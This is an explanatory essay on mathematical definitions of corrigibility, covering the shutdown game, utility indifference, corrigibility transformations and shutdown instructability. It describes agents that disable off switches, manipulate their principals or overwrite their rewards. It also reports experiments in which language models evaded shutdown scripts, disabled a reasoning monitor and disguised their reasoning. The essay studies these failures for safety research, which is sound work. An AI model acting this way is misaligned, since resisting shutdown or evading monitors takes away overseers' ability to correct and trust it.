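# Mathematical definitions of corrigibility: the formal measures proposed and why they are hard to optimise

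## What a formal measure of corrigibility has to capture

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct, redirect or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Those people are called the system's principal, whether they are a single operator, a company or a committee. Robert Miles suggested the name "corrigibility" in 2014. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term to the research literature in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they also tried to define part of the concept mathematically. They worried about a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal. Such a machine can foresee that its programmers will want to change the goal, and that change is a loss when measured by its current goal.

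### The shutdown problem in three steps

Soares and colleagues studied the crudest kind of correction, an off switch, in a game with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and acts again. The problem lies in the first step, because the agent may use it to disable the button or influence the people who would press it. The game is a small model for calculating incentives, and nobody expects to fit real systems with a literal button of this kind.

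The calculation uses a utility function, which assigns a number to every course of events, and an expected value, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that uninterrupted work is worth 10 to the agent, that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.4 if the agent leaves it alone, and that shutting down after a press is worth *c*. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × *c*, or 6 + 0.4*c*. Disabling the button reduces the value of the agent's work by 1 and rules out a press, so its expected value is 9. If *c* is 0, leaving the button alone is worth only 6, so the agent disables it.

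This agent may well obey every button press it observes, and will do so if ignoring a press is worth less than 0, but it arranges never to observe one.

One repair is to give the agent a reward, *c*, for shutting down. At *c* = 7.5 the agent is indifferent between preventing the press and leaving the button alone, and above that it leaves the button alone. If it can also frighten the programmers into pressing for certain, that option is worth *c*, and the agent prefers it to leaving the button alone once *c* exceeds 10. Soares and colleagues prove that both thresholds exist in general. The agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high.

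The agent behaves when its reward after a button press is between 7.5 and 10, but that range is unreliable. If the penalty for disabling the button is only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.75 and 10. If the penalty is 1 again but the agent's prospects improve so that work is worth 20, the range becomes 17.5 to 20, and a reward fixed at 9 is far too small. Soares and colleagues examined a repair called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same utility with or without a press, and found it insufficient.

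### The conditions of 2015

They asked for a utility function that meets five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
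5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

These five conditions are necessary, but an agent that meets all of them might still not be corrigible. Soares and colleagues say that a solution must meet "at least" these conditions and that they are not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. In their prose description, they also want an agent that repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and that does not deceive its programmers about anything. The five conditions forbid manipulation only where it concerns the shutdown button.

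The list deliberately concerns incentives. Soares and colleagues argue that if designers left the incentive to deceive in place and only penalised deception, the agent would have reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of "deception" misses. Even if the agent found none, the designers would have built a system that searches for them. A formal account therefore has to cover what an agent would do in situations that have not come up, as well as what it has done so far.

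### Policies, graphs and counterfactuals

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it can observe. In the shutdown game, it consists of a first action plus a final action for each possible observation. Two policies can prescribe the same actions in the situations that occurred and different actions in all others, so formal definitions mostly concern policies rather than single acts.

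Describing how a policy affects a person's control requires a causal model. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the shutdown game, the principal's wish to stop the AI has an arrow to the button press. The press and whether the button works both have arrows to whether the AI stops. The AI's first action has an arrow to whether the button works and, because the AI can talk to the principal, another to the principal's wish.

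An intervention sets one variable from outside, deleting the arrows into it and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. An example from Soares and colleagues shows how this differs from learning the variable's value. An agent receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it can build an arm that presses its own button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. An agent that evaluates its options conditional on "no press" therefore values building the arm at 10 and merely watching the coin at 5, so it builds the arm. If an intervention holds the button unpressed instead, the coin stays fair and both options are worth 5.

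A counterfactual describes how things would have gone if some part of what actually happened had been different. For example, if the principal let the AI run, we can ask whether it would have stopped had she wanted it off. To find out, we change her wish in the causal model, keep everything the wish did not cause, and work out the effects of the change.

Here are three first actions, on the assumption that she wants the AI off with probability 0.4 if it does not interfere, and that she presses whenever she wants it off:

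| First action | Chance that the AI ends up off | Does it stop if an intervention makes her want it off? | Chance that she wants it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 40% | Yes | 40% |
| Disable the button | 0% | No | 40% |
| Talk her out of wanting it off | 0% | Yes | 0% |

Checking whether the outcome follows the principal's wish detects an AI that disables her off switch, but misses one that persuades her not to use it. After the persuasion she can still switch the AI off, but the AI has changed whether she wants to. A measure that detects both must capture how her wish affects the outcome and where that wish came from. The second part is much harder, because telling her a relevant truth also changes what she wants, and a capable AI could often predict how.

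### Conditions, rewards and scores

Three kinds of mathematical object go by the name of a formalisation of corrigibility, and they do different work.

A policy either meets a condition or fails it. Conditions are well suited to proofs, since one can assume a class of environments and show that every optimal policy in it leaves the shutdown button working.

Training uses a reward to encourage the wanted behaviour in a learner, but the reward need not define corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), for instance, takes nearly any goal and constructs a version that accepts updates, using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward by doing so.

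A score ranks policies by corrigibility, so we can compare two systems, or this month's version of a system with last month's.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a research programme on shutdown that combines a condition on preferences, a training reward and a way of scoring trained agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues want agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. They train agents with a reward designed to produce this lack of preference, then grade them on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the run lengths that a policy brings about. In a small grid world, an agent whose runs last 2 steps half the time and 5 steps half the time scores 1 bit, and an agent that always secures the longer run scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length,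 averaged over the run lengths it brings about.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores. Thorstad objects that the second score, Usefulness, leaves out the performance lost by being neutral. If an agent can collect at most one coin in the short run and two in the long run, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins and an ordinary reward-maximiser gets 2, yet both have perfect Usefulness. With twenty coins in the long run, the averages are 10.5 and 20, and both agents still have perfect Usefulness. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and accept that their Usefulness differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

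A measure built for one of these purposes may not suit another. In particular, a score that ranks existing systems correctly can still be a bad training objective. Ranking a few systems only requires the score to be accurate for those systems, but an optimiser searches through policies that nobody has ranked and tends to settle on one that the score overrates.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) claims that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions across a certain class of environments. These environments contain an action that lets the agent overwrite its own reward with a large constant, and catastrophic states to which the reward wrongly gives a positive value. Nayebi's remedy is to use five separate terms (deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself),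 weighted so that they have a strict order of priority. The agent in his one-step theorem still maximises a single weighted sum, so the remedy works because of the content and order of the terms, even though they are combined into one number.

### One property or several

Nayebi's design follows the spirit of the 2015 paper by listing the requirements, giving each its own mathematics and combining them. Max Harms takes the opposite view in *0. CAST* (2024), the overview of a sequence of essays. He used to regard corrigibility as a "grab-bag of properties", but now thinks it is one fairly simple property from which obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and willingness to be shut down all follow. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four people who wrote the 2015 paper worked, though he presents the project as his own.

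His definition in English calls an agent corrigible if it "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws". The flaws may be in the agent's structure, its thoughts, its actions or their consequences, and the agent should take particular care not to cause problems the principal did not foresee. A flaw is anything the principal considers worse than some alternative, judged by the principal's own values. Empowering the principal means increasing the extent to which the principal's acting on those values produces the results they favour. "Freely" rules out the persuasion in the last row of the table. "Robustly" means that the agent keeps behaving this way even when damaged, or else halts and reports the damage.

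Corrigibility can be treated as a single property because its parts depend on each other. A person controls whether an AI stops only if the relevant information reaches them and the controls keep working. Somebody must also be able to repair any defects in the AI that would interfere with either. An agent with a reliable off switch therefore already needs most of the other parts of corrigibility. Harms contrasts this with an agent that is merely indifferent to its off button. The indifferent agent has no reason to repair the button when it breaks, and it might release a lethal pathogen because people get in its way for reasons unrelated to the button. In his view, the failure of attempts to build shutdownability separately is little evidence about whether corrigibility as a whole is achievable.

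The idea that corrigibility is a single property has some merit. Soares and colleagues noticed that their fourth and fifth conditions can conflict, because an agent may have to give up some ordinary work to make sure that its successors obey. A list of conditions gives no way to decide how much, whereas a single underlying quantity would. But the unity of the property is so far an intuition, supported by stories about how a corrigible assistant would behave, and one can find each behaviour desirable without being persuaded that they have a common source. The question matters in practice because Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, so anything the definition leaves out would also be missing from the agent. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes it the overriding objective for large general-purpose models.

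A toy score that Harms wrote for the shutdown game shows how far the English description of corrigibility is from a formula. The agent gets 50 points if the principal exists and can give commands that reflect the principal's preferences, gets 100 for following those commands, and loses 200 for manipulating the principal. Shutting down on command therefore earns 150, while talking the principal out of the command and then obeying whatever orders remain earns −50. The score gives the right answer only because it penalises "manipulating" without defining it. Harms calls it too coarse to be a real proposal. He then built a proper measure out of counterfactuals, though he remarked that he knew of no theory of counterfactuals that seemed to him coherent and complete. He later added a note to the overview that the formalism had "failed catastrophically".

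### Shutdown relative to circumstances

All of this assumes that an AI ought to shut down whenever its principal says so. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) states the standard version in three parts: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad replaces the button with a request. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent that urges people to switch it off before it does great harm is behaving well. Finally, he limits the duty to circumstances *C*. The agent shuts down on request in *C*, does not try to prevent requests in *C*, and otherwise pursues its goals.

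His reason is that different circumstances may call for different behaviour, and arguments about existential risk depend only on behaviour in *C*, the set of situations in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Evidence that an agent resists shutdown halfway through a harmless task does not establish that it would resist in *C*.

The experiments he discusses partly support this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most emphatic wording brought Grok 4 down to 2%. A measured rate of shutdown resistance therefore means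 very little unless we know what the model was told. Any graded score of corrigibility has the same problem, because it has to average over some set of situations, and the choice of set can move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

Thorstad also argues that a request changes what a sensible agent believes. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and stopping is worth 0. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, continuing has an expected value of 8.99. If an urgent request raises the chance to 1 in 20, the expected value drops to −40.5 and the agent stops of its own accord. Carey (2017) had already found a weakness in this kind of reasoning in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which studies agents that learn their goal from human behaviour. If the programmers made an error in specifying the possible reward functions, the agent's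 incentive to follow the instruction can vanish. In the example, if none of the agent's possible reward functions counts the outcome as a disaster, the agent still values continuing at 10 after an urgent request.

Thorstad disagrees with Soares and colleagues largely about how wrong an agent's values might be. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects an agent to ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe should explain why its values would be that bad. Soares and colleagues think corrigibility is meant for cases where the programmers failed to notice a mistake in the goal, and that a safeguard which works only when the goal is nearly right gives little protection in those cases.

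Making the duty to shut down conditional on *C* also means that someone has to decide whether *C* holds. Designers can specify the situations in advance, but they will miss some. If the agent decides instead, an agent that misunderstands the effects of its own actions will conclude that the duty does not apply, in just the cases where its principal most needs it to stop. An unconditional duty avoids that judgement, but the agent will then also shut down when someone presses the button by accident.

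## Definitions that a policy either meets or fails

### Paying the agent for the press

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, replaces the fixed reward for shutting down with an amount that the agent works out at the moment of the press. The payment is a difference between two expected returns, where a return is the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

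correction = expected return if nobody had pressed − expected return after the press

In the shutdown game above, with work worth 10, shutdown worth 0 and a penalty of 1 for disabling the button, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10. The agent then gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so leaving it alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9. If work becomes worth 20, the correction rises to 20, so leaving the button alone is worth 20 and disabling it is worth 19. The agent also gains nothing by frightening the programmers into pressing the button, so it will not give up any utility to do so.

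The agent has to calculate the correction from the right starting point. Carey examined a naive version that gives the agent the value it expects once it has reached the button. If that value is 8 and a detour around the button is worth 9, the agent takes the detour.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the correction to any change of reward, including a change of job. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and two in three customers look their age. At the door, the robot loses 1 for asking for ID. A human checks 1% of its wristband decisions, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake found. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

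A customer who looks under age has a 1 in 3 chance of being an adult. The expected penalty is about 0.007 for giving them a wristband and about 0.003 for refusing, so the door reward alone favours refusing. But the wristband will almost certainly lead to a drink sale. Over the whole evening, giving it is worth about 0.99 and refusing is worth 0, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. The correction, which arrives between the two jobs, subtracts the return the robot now expects at the bar. Only the door reward then affects its choice at the door, and it still serves drinks correctly afterwards.

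Another remedy makes the reward depend on an event that the agent's policy cannot affect, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an unriggable event. The robot's reward can refer to "this customer would have a wristband if the robot checked everyone's ID" instead of "this customer has a wristband". For an off switch, the event could be "the programmers would have pressed the button if the agent had done nothing". An agent with that reward has no reason to interfere with the button. But if it starts a fire and the programmers press the button, it carries on, because without the agent there would have been no fire and they would not have pressed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against this method where people need control over the agent in the actual world.

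An agent with utility indifference does respond to the actual press, but the correction also cancels its incentive to keep shutdown safe. Suppose a safe shutdown needs a valve whose maintenance lowers the agent's return by 0.1, and shutting down without the valve lowers it by 5. If the agent lets the valve fail, its expected return after a press drops from 0 to −5. The correction rises from 10 to 15, so the total is still 10 and the agent gains 0.1 by neglecting the valve.

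*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists three gaps in utility indifference. A utility-indifferent agent need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown, make sure that it receives the correct instruction, or avoid building subagents that resist shutdown. It also has no reason to preserve the correction that makes it indifferent because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, deleting that correction would not change its expected reward.

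Taylor's causal indifference (2016) closes some of these gaps. The agent judges a plan by its outcomes under two interventions, one that holds the button pressed and one that holds it unpressed. The agent now maintains the valve, because doing so loses 0.1 but prevents a loss of 5 in the pressed case. It also avoids building incorrigible subagents. But it still has no reason to keep the person at the button informed, because nothing it tells her can change what the intervention does.

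### The factory and the stop button

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a correction of this type on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press of a button that ends petrol production. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent does not lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent has a perfect simulator of its world and does no learning, so its behaviour depends only on what the reward favours.

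Without a correction, the agent switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button. But it lobbies to delay the press at every lobbying strength above zero that Holtman tried. Strength is the number of steps by which one act of lobbying delays the press. At strengths of 2 and 5, people never press the button.

Holtman first tried changing the value of an electric car after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. His correction function, *f*<sub>c</sub>, has the agent compute the balance for itself:

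*f*<sub>c</sub> = *V*(*R*<sub>N</sub>) − *V*(*R*<sub>S</sub>)

Here *V*(*R*<sub>N</sub>) and *V*(*R*<sub>S</sub>) are expected returns at the moment of the press, the first for an agent that keeps the normal reward and the second for an agent with the reward that applies after the press. Holtman uses a discount factor of 0.9, so each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before. If the factory ran forever, petrol production would be worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 and electric production 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so *f*<sub>c</sub> would be 100. The agent's total would then be 200 with or without a press, so by lobbying it would lose one petrol car a step and gain nothing.

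With *f*<sub>c</sub>, the agent did not lobby at any of the five strengths Holtman compared, from 0.2 to 5. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that. Holtman also proves that, with one further term, the agent meets all five of the 2015 conditions in a large set of possible worlds. He attributes part of the earlier negative result to a modelling choice by Soares and colleagues, who placed the agent's reward function outside the world. Nothing could damage it there, so their agent had no reason to protect it.

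The simulations also show the limits of the guarantee. If pressing or disabling the button raises that step's production by 1%, the agent does one or the other. If production stays the same, the agent is indifferent, and if production falls by 1%, it leaves the button alone. Designers therefore have to ensure that tampering lowers production, which Holtman thinks is usually easy. He also adds a visitor who offers free petrol cars if the agent will delete *f*<sub>c</sub>. The agent turns down 4 cars but accepts 6, then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but an agent with so much to lose may divert resources into defences against giant meteorites, or pay off anyone who makes a barely credible threat to alter its reward.

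### Goals that ignore the prospect of an update

Under the definition in Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, an agent that disables its button only to speed up production, and not to avoid correction, can still have a corrigible goal.

Hudson compares the real world with an altered one. In the real world, updates sent through designated channels change the agent's goal. In the altered world, the same updates arrive but leave the goal unchanged in certain future states. A goal is corrigible if the set of best actions is the same in both worlds, whichever future states are chosen, so the prospect of an update never changes what the agent does now. The agent that disables its button for speed passes, because it would do so in both worlds. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

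Hudson's transformation first gives every action an extra part, a free choice between accepting and refusing any update that arrives. The new goal then pays the agent as soon as it chooses an action, and gives no weight to later rewards:

reward = original goal's expected return from this action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts

The bonus δ can be any positive number. Suppose an agent has two ways to reach a target. It can walk straight there for a return of 20, crossing a tile that triggers a shutdown request nine times in ten, or it can first press a button that disables the tile, which takes longer and gives a return of 18.

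| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal, δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight there, refuse shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Walk straight there, accept shutdown | 2 | 21 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 18 | 18 |
| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 18 | 19 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing or, if designers forbid refusals, by disabling the tile. Under the transformed goal, it does best by walking straight there and accepting. It earns δ for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

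Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no value of its own on which goals the agent has. If the world also responds only to what the agent does, and not to the goal behind it, the transformed agent earns the same expected return as the untransformed agent would, measured by the original goal. This performance result holds only until the first update signal, when someone tries to correct the agent. The condition fails if people treat agents differently according to their goals, though Hudson expects such treatment to favour corrigible agents. An action that blocks updates without penalty also scores the same as one that leaves them alone, so here too designers have to penalise tampering.

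Hudson trained each of several versions of an agent 64 times in a gridworld much like the example. With only the designated shutdown tile active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, about as often as the tile signalled it. A standard agent accepted in 8% and refused in 86%. An agent that could not refuse pressed the disabling button in 80% of runs. Some of the gridworlds contained a second tile that sent shutdown signals through an undesignated channel, which the agent was meant to disable. An agent that is corrigible in this sense therefore defers only to whoever controls the designated channel. In a second gridworld, where accepting an update changed which fruit the agent picked, giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, although that agent sometimes skipped fruit to get updated.

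A further experiment gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt also said that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When it described the transformed goal, they disabled the monitor 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time, as expected, since the original goal stays in place. However, the prompt told the models what to value, and Hudson leaves to further experiments whether training can instil such a goal.

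### Five terms in order of priority

Holtman claims to meet all five of the 2015 conditions with a single reward, and Hudson claims the same, with an extension for subagents. Nayebi's proposition that no single reward can do this does not contradict either claim, because of the assumptions in its proof.

The environments in Nayebi's proposition are partially observable, so the agent acts on beliefs about a state it cannot fully see. In each environment, the agent can shut itself down and earn 0 from then on, and it can overwrite its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. He argues that the agent resists shutdown whenever continuing has positive value, that it overwrites its reward whenever it can, and that in some of these environments it will go through a catastrophe to reach a valuable resource.

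The argument about shutdown sets the value of shutting down at exactly 0, which excludes the compensating utility that utility indifference gives the agent at shutdown. The proof therefore shows only the starting point of Soares and colleagues, that an agent without this compensation resists shutdown.

Whether an agent overwrites its own reward function depends on how it values the change. Suppose the largest ordinary reward is 1 per time step, the replacement reward is 2.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive expects 2.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 25 from overwriting and at most 10 from ordinary work, so it overwrites. Holtman's agent evaluates the future with its current reward function, so it values overwriting at no more than 10, and usually less, because the altered agent would have no reason to keep working.

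The argument about catastrophes assumes that the reward wrongly favours them. Pursuing a mistaken reward violates the fifth condition only if "its ordinary goal" means the goal the designers intended rather than the one they wrote down.

Nayebi's own design is vulnerable to the argument about overwriting. In his theorem for several rounds, the agent maximises the discounted sum of a single weighted total, so it would have the same incentive as any other reward-maximiser to replace that total with a large constant if an action allowed it. The theorem for a single round avoids the problem because the agent can only disable the switch and act, wait for approval, or shut down. Nayebi says that in practice designers would hard-code the five terms, and the February 2026 workshop version adds a penalty for changing them.

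Here are the terms, with example weights that satisfy his inequalities if the impact penalty is always 0 or 1:

| Term | Value | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down unasked | 7 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
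| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of side measures, such as whether the power supply survives | 3 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The agent can score at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2 if it acts without approval, but scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 if it waits. Every optimal policy therefore waits, whatever the human knows and however irrationally she responds. Similar comparisons show that an optimal agent never lies and never has more impact than it needs to. It pursues the task within these limits.

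That freedom includes the agent's choice of words. Near the end of the proof, the agent picks, from the true statements with the least impact, the one with the best expected task result given how the human will respond. Unless the impact term leaves only one such statement, the agent can still persuade the human not to switch it off by choosing which truths to tell. Truthfulness therefore does not rule out the persuasion that the 2015 conditions were supposed to exclude.

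Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent learns the terms imperfectly. With the weights above, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has avoidable impact is at most 2⅓ times the sum of its planning error and four times the largest error in its learned total. Even with no planning error, a largest error of 0.05 gives a bound of 47%. The theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history, although his abstract refers to mean-squared error. A system can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations, which an optimiser may exploit.

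The guarantee becomes very weak over several rounds. Good behaviour now has to outweigh everything that could follow from it later, and Nayebi calculates that this requires a discount factor below 1/3 at best, unless designers clip the rewards. Because the top three weights all exceed the fourth, the condition in fact requires a discount factor below 1/9, which means the agent would have to care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. The bound also grows with each round. With a discount factor of 0.1 and five rounds, it multiplies the error by 11,111 before any other factor is applied.

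### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy his one-round theorem and still do harm. In his example, the task is worth −2 to the human, stopping is worth −1, and she approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and does the task, so she gets −2 rather than −1.

Carey and Everitt work out what has to accompany obedience if the human is to benefit. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

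- **Obedience.** If an intervention makes the human request shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever stopping has a higher expected value for her than continuing, given the information she has. The agent has to ensure this.
- **Caution.** Shutting down has an expected value of at least 0 for the human, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

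Suppose continuing is worth 6 to her in half of all cases and −10 in the other half, stopping is worth 0, and she can tell which case she is in.

| Situation | What happens in the bad cases | Expected value for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three conditions hold | She asks, and the agent stops | 3 |
| The agent is disobedient | She asks, and the agent continues | −2 |
| The agent persuades her that all is well | She does not ask | −2 |
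| The agent has made itself indispensable, so that stopping is worth −20 | She has no reason to ask | −2 |

In the last two rows, the agent is perfectly obedient because it would stop if she asked, but it has made sure that she doesn't ask. The indispensable agent doesn't need to deceive her, because continuing at −10 really is better than stopping at −20.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy always has a non-negative expected value for the human. Whenever stopping is better, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy's expected value is therefore at least as high as that of stopping every time, which must be 0 or more under the caution requirement.

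The guarantee concerns the human's overall benefit, so it permits a good deal of manipulation. In one example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the manipulation, she has no reason to request shutdown and the agent passes. A human who requests shutdown at every opportunity also counts as vigilant, although she gets no work out of the agent. Since vigilance depends on the person, the same agent can be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator but not with a careless one.

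Carey and Everitt define the property by behaviour and its consequences, not by intentions, so that people can test it without access to the agent's internals. Testing it still requires an account of what is good for the human, because vigilance and caution both refer to it. Nayebi regards this as an obstacle to practical use, though his own theorem about benefit to the human assumes vigilance and caution.

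A simpler definition, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, requires only that the agent stops whenever stopping is better for the human. This does not guarantee that the human has control. In their running example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still meets the definition because it has worked out what the user really values and shuts down whenever it should.

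### Two policies that both fail

An agent is obedient only if it obeys with probability exactly 1. Schlatter and colleagues found that Grok 4 evaded shutdown in 72% of runs under one instruction and 2% under another, and by this definition it is disobedient in both cases. A careful design can also fail along with a careless one. Holtman imagines a universe in which an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function. No agent is corrigible there, even one that behaved impeccably before the damage.

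Counting failures would distinguish the two results for Grok 4, because both are failures of the same condition, but it does not help when systems fail different conditions. Suppose one system ignores 1 request in 100 but always keeps its operator informed, while another obeys every request but misleads its operator in 1 case in 100. Neither is shutdown instructable. The definition does not specify how many cases of misleading the operator are as bad as one ignored request, so it cannot be used to decide which system is closer to meeting it.

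Nayebi's weights do not supply such an exchange rate, because the inequalities set only minimum gaps between them. With the weights in the table, a system loses 14 points in deference and up to 5 in switch access each time it acts without approval, and 8 points in truthfulness each time it lies. A system that acts without approval once in 100 rounds therefore loses at most 0.19 points a round, and one that lies three times in 100 rounds loses 0.24, so the second ranks lower. But the inequalities also allow a weight of 100 for deference, and the first system then loses at least 2 points a round and ranks far below the second. An optimal agent waits for approval and tells the truth under either set of weights.

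## Human influence over the AI's policy, measured in bits

### Why no ranking of final states is enough

Turner (2021), in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, asks which goals would lead an agent to let people change its policy. In the small world he examines, the agent is open to every correction only if it values all outcomes equally.

VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Two of the axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences don't run in circles. The other two concern mixtures of gambles. An agent that violates any of these axioms is incoherent in this technical sense.

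Turner's world has three locations, A, B and C. The agent starts at B and has ten time steps, and its reward depends on its state at the last step. It can first move left, move right, stay put or disable the correction mechanism. If it disables the mechanism, it can move freely afterwards. Otherwise, people correct it, and its new policy takes it to A. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

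Suppose first that the reward depends only on the location. Strict corrigibility is then impossible, because an agent that has disabled the mechanism can still walk to A, so accepting correction is never strictly better than refusing it. Weak corrigibility requires that no location has a higher reward than A. But people also want to be able to send the agent to B or C instead. For the agent to be weakly corrigible to all three corrections, all three locations must have the same reward, which leaves the agent no reason to do anything in particular.

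The reward could also depend on whether people have corrected the agent. If the agent gets a reward of 2 in every state where it has been corrected and 1 in every other state, it always accepts correction. But if people would correct it only if it manipulated them, it will manipulate them into correcting it.

The conflict comes from the assumption that the agent has one fixed ranking of final states, however the world works. To avoid talking people out of a correction they are about to make, the agent has to rank ending up corrected above ending up uncorrected. But that ranking gives it a reason to provoke a correction when people are about to leave it alone, and preventing this requires the opposite ranking.

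A reader's comment on Turner's essay describes a man who will decide at step 2, of his own accord, to correct the agent. At step 1 the agent could instead manipulate him into the same decision and erase his memory of it. The world ends up in the same state either way, so an agent whose objective depends only on the final state has no reason to avoid manipulating him.

### Ways around the argument

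Another reader applied Holtman's correction to the three-location world. With the correction, the agent gains nothing by manipulating people, but Turner replied that it also loses nothing by doing so, and manipulation is therefore still among its optimal policies.

Another objection is that the proof covers only rewards for the end of a run. A reward based on the whole course of events can penalise disabling the mechanism. Turner accepts that this may help, but calls it a "hacky prohibition". Such a penalty works for an action that the designers have already identified as bad. Manipulation is harder to penalise, because whether a remark manipulated someone depends on what she would have done otherwise, and a record of events doesn't show that.

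Turner also describes a reward to which the argument does not apply, because the reward changes with how the world works. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of side goals, compared with the ability it would have if it did nothing. If doing nothing would lead to a correction that keeps the agent at A or C, avoiding the correction changes its abilities a great deal and brings a large penalty. But the method protects an off switch only in a narrow range of situations, such as when doing nothing would lead to immediate shutdown.

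It is also unclear how much incoherence matters. The usual argument for the axioms is that someone could offer an incoherent agent a series of trades that leaves it worse off. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that such arguments need substantive assumptions, so they do not prove that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the axioms. In 2023 Turner added a note describing his essay as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that real policies are not optimal, and that the reward in training usually serves to update a network rather than to give it a goal.

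The argument still shows that a measure of corrigibility should apply to policies, because a policy also covers how the agent would respond to choices that people never make.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory provides a way to measure how much one thing depends on another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the number of bits that observing *Y* reveals about *X*, on average:

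*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)]

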